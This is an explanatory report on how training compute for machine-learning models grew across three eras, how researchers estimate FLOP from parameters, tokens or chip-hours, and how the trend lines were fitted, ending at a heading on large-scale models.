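# Three eras of compute in machine learning, and how the largest training runs came to a few companies

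## What training compute is and why its history matters

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to make a machine-learning model, a program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers have estimated this number for models going back to the 1950s, and their estimates span more than twenty powers of ten.

In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues divided that history into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute grew slowly, roughly in step with improvements in computer chips. It then grew much faster as researchers took up deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI. In late 2015, large companies began training a separate group of models that used far more compute than other models of the time. Sevilla and colleagues were less sure of this last division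 than of the change around 2010.

### What happens in a training run

Deep learning uses neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers make up most of the model's parameters. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to knobs that training turns a little at a time. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters.

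Before training, the parameters hold more or less random values and the model's output is useless. One training step for a language model goes roughly as follows. The computer breaks a stretch of text into tokens, the units such models process (three English words make about four tokens). It passes the tokens through the layers, multiplying by the parameters and adding up the results, to predict the next token. It compares the prediction with the actual next token. It then works backwards through the layers to find out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error, and shifts each parameter a small distance in that direction.

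A single step changes very little, so a training run repeats it across a huge dataset. Our World in Data estimates that GPT-2 learned from 4 billion tokens in 2019 and GPT-4 from almost 13 trillion in 2023. In the simplest designs, every parameter is used to process every token, so doubling both the parameters and the data takes about four times the arithmetic. This is one reason compute has grown faster than either the number of parameters or the amount of data.

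Much of this arithmetic can be done in parallel, which suits chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed for computer graphics, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google developed for machine learning. The main phase of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed.

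The main phase of training is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of data in a very large dataset. Developers then refine the model, often by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. Inference also takes arithmetic, and a great deal when millions of people use the model, but the arithmetic used to serve them after release doesn't count as training compute.

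### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, held in a format that can represent fractions and very large values. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. Multiplying speed by time gives the amount of compute. Some writers use "FLOPs" for the amount and "FLOPS" for the speed, which can be confusing. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that laid the groundwork for this field, uses the petaflop/s-day. This unit equals 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

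One high-end graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 3090, would perform about 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP if it ran at full capacity for a year, according to Our World in Data. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many people treat as the start of deep learning, took about 5 × 10^17 FLOP to train by OpenAI's estimate. The card could do that much arithmetic in about four hours. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a public database of AI models. The same card would need about 450,000 years to do that much. Grok 4 took about a billion times as much compute as AlexNet, a difference of nine orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten).

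Every training compute figure depends on counting conventions, and Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* describes those used in Epoch AI's database. Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one instruction, which the database counts as two FLOP. Its totals include both pre-training and fine-tuning. For some old models that used whole-number arithmetic, it counts integer operations instead. It doesn't adjust for precision, so a 16-bit operation counts the same as a more precise 32-bit one, even though modern chips usually perform 16-bit operations faster.

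The 2022 study also counted only the final training run. It left out trial experiments and abandoned runs because researchers generally do not report them, according to Epoch AI's summary of the study, *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). A model's training compute is therefore less than the total compute its developer used to produce it, and outsiders can rarely establish by how much.

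### Growth rates and logarithmic charts

Most writing on this subject states growth as a doubling time, the time that an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is *d* months, a year contains 12/*d* doublings, and the quantity grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/*d*).

The table below applies this formula to the doubling times that Sevilla and colleagues found for three groups of models, to the current rate for leading language models in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and to OpenAI's 2018 figure. The last column shows what each rate would produce over a decade, though some of the rates did not last that long.

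| Models | Doubling time | Growth per year | OOMs per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone models, 1952–2010 | 21.3 months | 1.5× | 0.17 | 50× |
| Large-scale models, late 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3× | 0.36 | 4,500× |
| Other milestone models, 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3× | 0.63 | 2.2 million× |
| Frontier language models since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5× | 0.7 | 9 million× |
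| Largest runs, 2012–2018 (OpenAI) | 3.4 months | 11.5× | 1.06 | 42 billion× |

Over ten years, doubling times of 5.7 and 3.4 months lead to amounts of training compute that differ by a factor of about 19,000, so a disagreement of a couple of months matters a good deal to anyone extending the trend.

OpenAI found that AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, took 300,000 times as much compute to train as AlexNet. That is about 18.2 doublings, which would take 62 months at 3.4 months each. This fits the five years between the two systems.

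On an ordinary chart, growth of this kind looks like a flat line with a spike at the right-hand edge, because the latest models use far more compute than earlier ones. Researchers therefore use a logarithmic axis, on which each step multiplies the value by a fixed factor, commonly 10 or 100, instead of adding a fixed amount. Steady exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line bends upwards, the growth rate has risen. Two parallel lines mean that training compute is growing equally fast for two groups of models, with a constant ratio between them.

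A reader can calculate the doubling time from the slope. One doubling is about 0.30 of an order of magnitude, so a line that climbs *s* orders of magnitude a year has a doubling time of about 3.6/*s* months. At 0.7 a year, this gives 5.2 months, as in the table. But the scale makes large differences look small. If each gridline marks ten times as much compute as the last, two models separated by half the distance between gridlines differ about threefold in compute.

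### Moore's law as a yardstick

Sevilla and colleagues, like OpenAI before them, compared the growth of training compute with Moore's law. In the mid-1960s Gordon Moore, then head of research and development at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, plotted the number of components on a chip at the lowest cost per component and drew a line through the five data points. He projected a doubling every year, to 65,000 components by 1975. The Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts that Moore, by then at Intel, slowed the expected rate in 1975 to a doubling every two years, the version now called Moore's law. By the formula above, that is growth of 1.4 times a year.

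Strictly, Moore's law concerns how many components fit on a chip, though many writers use it to mean that computing performance doubles every two years. It began as an extrapolation that the chip industry then took as a target and worked to meet, so it is not a law of nature.

Moore's law is a useful baseline for growth in training compute. If a laboratory spent the same amount on chips every year and ran them for the same length of time, its training compute would grow about as fast as chips improved. Better chips therefore largely explain growth near Moore's law, but much faster growth means that somebody is buying more chips, running them for longer or getting more out of each one.

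*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Heim, 2023), a co-author's short summary of the 2022 study, reports that the compute behind notable models grew by a factor of 55 million over twelve years, while the performance of the best supercomputer grew by a factor of about 245. Moore's law would have given a factor of 64. Compute for the models doubled about every 5.6 months, and supercomputer performance about every 18 months. Epoch AI's summary of the same study gives a much larger factor for the models, 10 billion since 2010. Over twelve years this would imply a doubling every 4.3 months, which does not fit the five to six months that the summary reports. The larger number may come from comparing individual models at either end of the period rather than points on the fitted line. The 55 million figure is safer to quote because it agrees with the fitted trend.

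### Why researchers track compute

Progress in machine learning depends on algorithms, data and compute. Sevilla and colleagues chose to study compute because it is the "most readily quantified" of the three, and OpenAI had given nearly the same reason in 2018.

Data and algorithms are harder to measure than compute. A training set may consist of labelled photographs, web pages or games that a program plays against itself. No common unit covers them all, and counting examples doesn't measure their quality. Algorithms have no natural unit, so researchers gauge progress indirectly, by estimating how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. These estimates are imprecise; Bengio and colleagues cite a range of twofold to sixfold improvement a year. Compute can be counted in operations, which lets researchers compare a network from 1959 with one from 2025, or a Go program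 with a translation program, although the counts are themselves estimates.

Training compute matters because it affects what models can do. Within a given type of model, more compute has lowered prediction error in a regular way, a pattern that researchers describe with scaling laws. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI considered this link to capability when they decided which compute to count. The speed of a single chip or the capacity of the biggest data centre would have been easier to look up, but they chose the compute used to train a single model because they judged it most likely to track how powerful the best models are.

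Compute is easy to measure, but it can be a misleading guide to a result's importance. OpenAI itself listed influential results that had needed very little compute. The 2017 experiments that introduced the transformer, the network design behind most of today's leading models, used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, used nearly 20,000 times as much, and it would be hard to argue that it has influenced later models more.

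### What the history is meant to answer

People study this record mainly to learn how fast AI capability will advance and who will be able to afford to advance it.

The argument about capability is that past compute helps predict future compute, which in turn helps predict what models will be able to do. For the first prediction, Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* recommends that rate as the baseline, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The adjustment can be large. Bengio and colleagues note that growth of five times a year until 2030 would mean training runs with roughly 3,000 times today's compute, but they also cite forecasts of a 125-fold increase by 2030 without hard limits in energy, chips or data. The second prediction is weaker still, because scaling laws predict a technical measure of error, and a lower error does not translate neatly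 into useful abilities.

The evidence on who can pay is stronger. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. Their estimate spreads the price of the chips over the chips' working life. At that rate, costs double every nine and a half months and rise about a thousandfold in eight years. Costs rise more slowly than compute because each generation of chips delivers more operations per dollar, but few budgets outside the largest companies grow nearly as fast as these costs. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a current frontier run at about $500 million.

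In an addendum to its 2018 analysis, OpenAI suggested that governments consider more funding for academic AI research because some of that research was becoming too expensive. Sevilla and colleagues wrote in 2022 that cutting-edge research had become "synonymous with access to large compute budgets" and the expertise to use them.

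## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Some developers publish a model's training compute, but researchers often have to estimate it. Amodei and Hernandez described two methods in OpenAI's 2018 analysis, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* later explained both in more detail. One counts the operations that training must have needed, based on the model and its training data. The other calculates how much arithmetic the chips did, based on the chips used and how long they ran. The methods need different information, so when a developer publishes enough for both, researchers can check one against the other.

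### Starting from the model and its data

The forward pass, which runs a token through the network, takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass calculates how each layer's parameters affect the error and how the layer's inputs affect it. The previous layer's calculations use the second result. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter, for a total of about six per token.

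For a model with *N* parameters that trains on *D* tokens, this gives

training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*.

If the developer goes through the same data more than once, *D* includes every repeat. The formula leaves out the computation needed to change the parameters, which is small because the computer adds up the corrections from a large batch of tokens before each change.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP.

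Llama 3.1 405B, the largest language model Meta released in July 2024, is a better test because Meta published so much about it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, and the paper's own figure is 3.8 × 10^25, about 120 times the compute used to train GPT-3.

The table applies the formula to these two models and three others. The figures for Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, come from *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that still uses this formula.

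| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. Gopher and Chinchilla, both from Google's DeepMind, took nearly the same compute, although Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on four times the data. Qwen3-8B has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters but took more than five times the compute.

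### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula assumes a dense model, one that uses every parameter on every token. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, with many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, *N* should be the number of active parameters, the ones that process a given token. If a model has 400 billion parameters and uses 40 billion per token, setting *N* to the total overstates its compute tenfold.

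Assuming two operations per parameter in a forward pass underestimates the compute of older image-recognition networks. These convolutional networks apply the same small set of parameters at many positions in a picture, so they perform far more than two operations per parameter. For these models, Epoch AI counts connections instead, adding up the arithmetic layer by layer.

For the original transformer of 2017, a layer-by-layer count gives a lower estimate than the simple formula. The model has 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens in all. The simple formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, while the layer-by-layer count in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its model database, gives 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers, which the computer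 looks up without doing any multiplication. OpenAI's 2018 figure for the same training run converts to 7.7 × 10^18.

The formula also leaves out part of the work in a transformer's attention layers, which compare each token with others in the same stretch of text. These comparisons use no parameters, and the arithmetic they take per token rises with the length of the text. Llama 3.1 405B did most of its training on stretches of 8,192 tokens. Nvidia puts the arithmetic for one such stretch at 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP, about 9% more than the simple formula gives. Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened the stretches in stages to about 131,000 tokens. At that length, the comparisons take more arithmetic than the operations that use the parameters, according to Epoch AI's formula for attention layers. Meta used only about 800 billion tokens for this stage, partly to limit the computation.

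### Starting from the chips and the time

The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation.

The number of chips and the training time often appear as a single figure in chip-hours or chip-days. The chip's peak speed comes from the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the training run achieves.

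For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model card, which Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* reproduces, gives 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With 16,384 chips, the most that Meta used at once, this is about 78 days of continuous running. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format for which Meta reports its utilisation. At 40% utilisation the calculation is

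30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This estimate is 16% higher than the 3.8 × 10^25 from the first method. Meta reports utilisation between 38% and 43% at different stages, and even at 38% the estimate would be about 10% higher than the first.

At least two things could explain the difference. One is that the chips weren't training all the time. In one 54-day period the job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those stops were unplanned, most of them caused by confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A single failed chip could force the whole job to restart. Meta says that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If the chip-hours include the rest, up to a tenth of them did no useful training, and removing a tenth lowers the estimate to about 4.0 × 10^25.

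The other reason is that the simple formula leaves out some of the arithmetic. Including attention and the long-text stage brings the count to between 4.0 and 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, depending on how the attention comparisons are counted and whether the 15.6 trillion tokens include the 800 billion. The hardware estimate falls within that range. Meta's published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation matters more, but a 16% gap is small for this kind of estimate.

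### Peak speed and utilisation

Choosing the wrong peak speed can cause a larger error. The H100's peak in an 8-bit format is 1,979 trillion operations per second, so an analyst who read the wrong line of the data sheet would double the estimate. Some data sheets also list a higher speed that assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications. Epoch AI considers sparsity relevant only to inference.

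Papers often leave out the number format, so Epoch AI guesses it from the date and the developer. It assumes 32-bit arithmetic for most work before 2019, and a faster 16-bit format for later large models from companies. Companies have engineers and a financial reason to speed up their runs, while the doctoral students Epoch AI asked mostly kept the default settings. If a paper doesn't name the chip either, Epoch AI may use the average speed of the chips in other papers from that year.

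Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that generates pictures, is a typical case. OpenAI said that training the large version took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, but did not give the number format. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which the chip's peak is 125 trillion operations per second, and 30% utilisation. This gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Utilisation stays well below 100% partly because chips can do arithmetic faster than memory can supply the numbers. In a large cluster, chips must also wait for results from other chips. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384, utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, because each group of chips had a smaller share of the batch to work on.

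Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilisation for large language models when the developer gives no figure. It cites reported values of 25% for GPT-3, 39% for Google's translation model GShard and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, all within a factor of two of 30%. Epoch AI still prefers to count operations when it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing utilisation.

### How large the errors are

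Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models with enough published detail and found that the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. Partly because of such comparisons, Sevilla and colleagues expected most of the estimates in their 2022 dataset to be right within a factor of about two, and they allowed for errors of this size when fitting their trends. The comparison probably makes the methods look somewhat more accurate than they are, because it could only include well-documented models.

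The training compute of frontier language models has recently doubled about every five months, so an estimate that is off by a factor of two shifts a model by about five months along the trend. Such an error hardly shows in a record covering more than twenty orders of magnitude, but it can easily change which of two models from the same year appears to have used more compute.

Epoch AI now grades the entries in its database by how uncertain they are. Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

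| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | The developer reports the details, or only utilisation is missing |
| Likely | 10 times lower to 10 times higher | An important detail, such as number format, is missing |
| Speculative | 31 times lower to 31 times higher | Chips and training time are themselves guesses |

MedBERT falls in the middle grade. It trained for a week on one V100, but its developers did not state the number format or whether they used the chip's specialised matrix units, which could change the compute estimate fourfold. The grade is set by the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters and dataset size), so a compute figure can be more reliable than its grade suggests.

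Estimates of growth rates also depend on whether the errors change over time. If every compute estimate were too low by the same factor, the line on a logarithmic chart would be lower but have the same slope, so the doubling time would not change. If recent estimates were too low by a larger factor than old ones, the chart would understate growth.

### What the figure leaves out

Both methods normally cover only the final training run, as in the 2022 study. Much of the compute they leave out is spent searching for good hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers or the size of each adjustment to the parameters. This search can involve many training runs.

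*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes some of this extra work unusually clearly. To choose the size of the final model, Meta trained a series of smaller ones, with between 40 million and 16 billion parameters, using from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP each. Even the largest of these runs used less than 0.03% of the compute of the final run, so a hundred of them would have added under 3%. Meta also trained groups of small models to choose the mixture of web text, code and mathematics, then tested each promising mixture on a larger model. The paper does not give the total compute used for all these experiments.

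The smaller models in a family also get separate entries. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B together took 8.46 million chip-hours, about 22% of the total for the three sizes. An estimate of the 405B model's cost would leave these hours out, but Meta still had to pay for them.

The figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP covers only pre-training, so it also omits the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model. During post-training, the stage in which Meta taught the model to follow instructions, an earlier version of the model typically generated 10 to 30 answers to each prompt. A second model scored them, and Meta kept the best one for training. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about two operations per parameter, while training on it takes about six. But generating 20 answers of equal length with a model of the same size would take about 40 operations per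 parameter for each token kept, almost seven times as many as training on that token once.

For Llama 3.1, these amounts were probably small compared with pre-training, since the post-training data was far smaller than the 15.6 trillion tokens used in pre-training. If a company generates much more data or runs more experiments, the final run can be a much smaller share of its compute spending.

### Models whose developers disclose nothing

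Neither method works directly when a company withholds the number of parameters, the amount of data and its hardware details. Researchers may still be able to make a rough hardware estimate from indirect evidence, such as press reports about the company's chips or announcements about its data centres. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 rests on such second-hand reports. Epoch AI grades it as speculative, with a range from 31 times lower to 31 times higher, so the top of the range is nearly a thousand times the bottom.

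Another approach estimates compute from a model's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Epoch AI collects the scores of models with known training compute and fits an S-shaped curve relating compute to score on each benchmark. It then uses the curve to find the amount of compute that would normally go with the score of a model whose compute is undisclosed. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate steadier. Epoch AI tests the method by leaving out some scores and checking whether the estimates still look reasonable, and it also considers what it knows about the developer's chips.

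There is some evidence that this relationship holds within a family of models. Meta used small models trained on at most 10^22 FLOP, along with its older Llama 2 models, to predict how the 405B model would score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. The prediction was only slightly too low, although the 405B model was trained with almost 4,000 times as much compute as the largest small model.

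The relationship between benchmark scores and compute is looser across companies. A developer with better data or algorithms can reach the same score with less compute, so the benchmark method would overestimate how much it used. Bengio and colleagues cite algorithmic progress of two to six times a year, which could produce an error of that size for a model only a year newer than those used to fit the curve. Epoch AI therefore restricted the comparison to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family when it estimated the compute of leading 2024 models. The method is also less precise near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens and a difference of a point or two in the score can correspond to a very large difference in compute.

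Estimates made this way can't be used as evidence that more compute improves benchmark scores, because they are based on that assumption. Epoch AI labels them in its database so that researchers can exclude them from studies of that relationship.

Better disclosure would remove much of this guesswork. In an opinion piece announced in *Please Report Your Compute*, Epoch AI researchers asked developers to report compute consistently. They argued that this would help others separate the effects of scale from those of new algorithms and give regulators a measurable quantity to work with.

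As of September 2026, Epoch AI had not estimated any 2026 model to have used more training compute than Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and which it puts at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company may have trained a model with more compute, since the comparison leaves out runs that have no published estimate.

The estimated compute for Grok 4 is about 13 times that of Llama 3.1 405B. On H100 chips at 40% utilisation, a run of that size would take roughly 350 million chip-hours, or almost five months on 100,000 chips. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, Grok 4 would still have used more than four times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B. If it were a tenth, the two models would have used similar amounts. These estimates are most uncertain for recent frontier models, which matter most for extending the trend.

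## The three eras and how they were fitted

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 estimates of training compute for models from 1952 to 2022, compared with about 15 in OpenAI's 2018 analysis. With many estimates spread over decades, an error of a factor of two or three in one of them affects the trend much less. The researchers fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute, one for each period and, from late 2015, one for each of two groups of models. The three eras are an interpretation of those lines, so they depend on which models the researchers included and where they placed the dividing dates.

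### Choosing the models

Sevilla and colleagues called the models in their dataset milestone models. To qualify, a paper had to describe a system that learns, report experimental results and aim to improve on the state of the art, the best performance yet reached on a task. It also needed at least one of the following: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a major advance on the state of the art, or use in a notable setting such as a search engine. When several papers described the same system, the researchers kept the most influential one.

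*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* drew its candidate models from literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, lists of highly cited conference papers and suggestions from individuals. Papers from 2020 onwards had not had time to gather citations, so the researchers used their own judgement to select from them. This matters most for the large-scale trend, which covers little more than six years, about a third of them from 2020 onwards.

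The researchers have kept expanding the dataset, which is now Epoch AI's model database, and have changed the rules. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, which documents the current criteria, a model can now qualify as notable by having more than 5,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. *Inclusion* notes that the database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, a learning machine from the early 1950s, although it has no paper of its own, but excludes a theoretical study of the same kind of system because that study reports no trained model.

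### Fitting the lines

For each period and group of models, Sevilla and colleagues fitted a log-linear regression, which is a straight line through the logarithms of the compute estimates:

log₁₀(training compute) = *a* + *b* × year.

The slope *b* is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year, which converts directly into a doubling time.

Before fitting, they removed models that had used unusually little compute for their time. They compared each model with others published within a year and a half of it and calculated a Z-score:

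*Z* = (log compute of the model − average log compute of its neighbours) / standard deviation of the neighbours' log compute.

If a model's neighbours average 10^19 FLOP with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, a model trained with 10^16 FLOP has a Z-score of −2. Sevilla and colleagues dropped models below −2, which removed five of the 123. Most of the five came from fairly new areas of research, such as poker, the cooperative card game Hanabi and simulated hide-and-seek. They kept models at the other extreme by default because they wanted to study the most compute-intensive models.

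Sevilla and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how uncertain each slope was. For each regression, they drew 1,000 new samples from the original models, with repeats allowed, so some models appeared more than once in a sample and others not at all. In each sample, they multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between one half and two, to allow for errors in the estimates, then fitted a line and recorded its slope. The middle 95% of these slopes gives the confidence interval.

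The random factor probably adds little to the intervals, because it changes a model's compute estimate by at most 0.3 orders of magnitude, while milestone models from the same year often differ by several. The bootstrap also treats each error as independent and, as described, takes the dividing dates and the list of large-scale models as given. The intervals therefore leave out uncertainty about those choices.

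### The main results

The table gives the paper's summary of its three trends. "Regular-scale" models are those left after removing the low-compute outliers and the large-scale models.

| Period | Models | Compute at start and end of trend (FLOP) | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19, all | 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | 72, regular-scale | 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^18 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
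| September 2015–2022 | 16, large-scale | 4 × 10^21 to 8 × 10^23 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

The intervals for the first two periods are far apart, so the evidence for faster growth after about 2010 is strong even with only 19 early models. The intervals for the regular-scale and large-scale trends overlap between 7.7 and 9.0 months, so on these figures alone, slower growth among the large-scale models is likely but not certain.

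The end value in the second row can't be the level of compute in 2022. Starting from 7 × 10^14 FLOP and doubling every 5.7 months, the trend would pass that value, 2 × 10^18 FLOP, in mid-2015 and reach about 3 × 10^22 by the start of 2022. The value probably belongs to the years before the large-scale trend began. A regression in the paper's appendix, on 72 regular-scale models from AlexNet in September 2012 to February 2022, ends at 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The 55 million-fold growth over twelve years that Sevilla and colleagues reported elsewhere also requires an end value of about that size. The appendix regression has the same doubling time of 5.7 months but a narrower interval, 5.0 to 6.8 months, which does not overlap with the interval for large-scale models.

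The paper also rounds its results inconsistently. The doubling time for the first era is 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the tables and 18 in the conclusion. All three lie within the confidence interval, but over 58 years a doubling time of 18 months produces 64 times as much growth as one of 21.3. From here on, this report uses the doubling times in the table for all three eras.

The next table lists some systems from each trend, with estimates from an August 2026 copy of Epoch AI's database. Some of these estimates may differ from the figures used in the 2022 regressions.

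| System | Year | Task | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deep learning** | | | |
| Perceptron Mark I | 1957 | Recognising simple patterns | 6.9 × 10^5 |
| NetTalk | 1987 | Pronouncing written English | 2.8 × 10^10 |
| TD-Gammon | 1992 | Backgammon | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | Reading handwritten digits | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| **Deep learning, regular scale** | | | |
| AlexNet | 2012 | Image recognition | 4.7 × 10^17 |
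| VGG16 | 2014 | Image recognition | 1.2 × 10^19 |
| GPT-1 | 2018 | Language | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| **Large scale** | | | |
| AlphaGo Fan | 2015 | Go | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 2016 | Go | 1.9 × 10^21 |
| AlphaStar | 2019 | The video game StarCraft II | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Language | 3.1 × 10^23 |

### Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010

Over the first 58 years, the fitted line rises from 3 × 10^4 to 2 × 10^14 FLOP, a factor of about 7 billion. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a factor of about 540 million. The two differ by a factor of about 12, so better chips could account for most of the growth. The confidence interval for the doubling time includes 24 months, so the data are consistent with growth at exactly the pace of Moore's law.

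Individual systems fall far from any smooth trend line. LeNet-5, a network that read handwritten digits, used less than a sixth of the compute of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program published six years earlier. ADALINE, a simple network built at Stanford in 1960, used 6,600 operations, about a hundredth of what the Perceptron had used three years before. Researchers in this period rarely tried to use as much computing as possible, so a model's compute depended more on its task than on the limits of the time.

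Sevilla and colleagues checked the trend against record-setting models, which used more compute than any earlier model. The ten record-setters up to 2009 give a doubling time of 19.9 months, with an interval of 14.4 to 30.4 months. This estimate agrees well with the main result, though they warned against relying on this kind of regression because outliers can dominate it.

Later additions to the database show how thin the early evidence was. Epoch AI now lists SB-LM, a 2007 language model trained on 1,500 processors, at 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP. That is three times the figure for AlexNet, which came five years later, and nearly 20,000 times the level of the fitted line in mid-2007. The 2022 dataset almost certainly did not contain SB-LM, because its trend in record-setting models had reached only about 3 × 10^14 FLOP by 2009. SB-LM was far from typical, and one model doesn't overturn a trend, but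 adding it near the end of a line fitted to 19 models would make the line somewhat steeper and the change around 2010 look less sudden.

### Deep learning, and why it starts in 2010

Histories of deep learning commonly begin in 2012, when AlexNet beat its competitors by a wide margin in ImageNet, a contest in recognising objects in photographs. Sevilla and colleagues accepted that the date was debatable but argued for 2010. They reasoned that earlier systems already had the features that made AlexNet stand out, namely its size, its use of graphics chips and its performance.

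Networks at least as large as AlexNet had existed since the early 2000s, and in 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues trained networks with up to nine hidden layers (the layers between input and output), compared with AlexNet's eight. Researchers had described the value of GPUs for machine learning in 2005 and trained convolutional networks on them by 2006. In 2009 a Stanford group used GPUs for a network with 100 million parameters.

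Deep networks had also won clearly before AlexNet. The networks that Cireşan and colleagues trained in 2010 and 2011 made large gains on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another of their systems beat every entry that used traditional methods in a contest to recognise traffic signs. In 2010, a language model by Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues outperformed all its rivals on text from the *Wall Street Journal*.

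Speech recognition provides separate evidence because specialists in that field changed their minds before the ImageNet result. At a workshop in 2009, Li Deng, Dong Yu and Geoffrey Hinton suggested that the field would need deep networks with efficient learning methods to overcome its difficulties. By 2012, before AlexNet's win, four leading speech laboratories had jointly published the view that such networks would bring major advances.

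Sevilla and colleagues chose 2010 without a statistical search for the year in which the slope changed, but a different choice would hardly have altered the growth rate. The regression that starts with AlexNet gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, the same as the main table gives for 2010 onwards. The exact date matters for a history of deep learning, but very little for a forecast based on this trend.

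Chip improvements alone can't explain growth at this rate. VGG16, a deeper image-recognition network from Oxford, used about 25 times as much compute as AlexNet had two years earlier. Growth was still uneven. DeepMind's DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games in 2013, used less than a hundredth of AlexNet's compute, according to Epoch AI's database.

The record-setting models from 2009 to 2016 also support the main result, though more weakly. Sevilla and colleagues had only seven of these models, and estimated a doubling time of 7.2 months, with an interval of 3.1 to 11.9 months.

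### AlphaGo and the large-scale models

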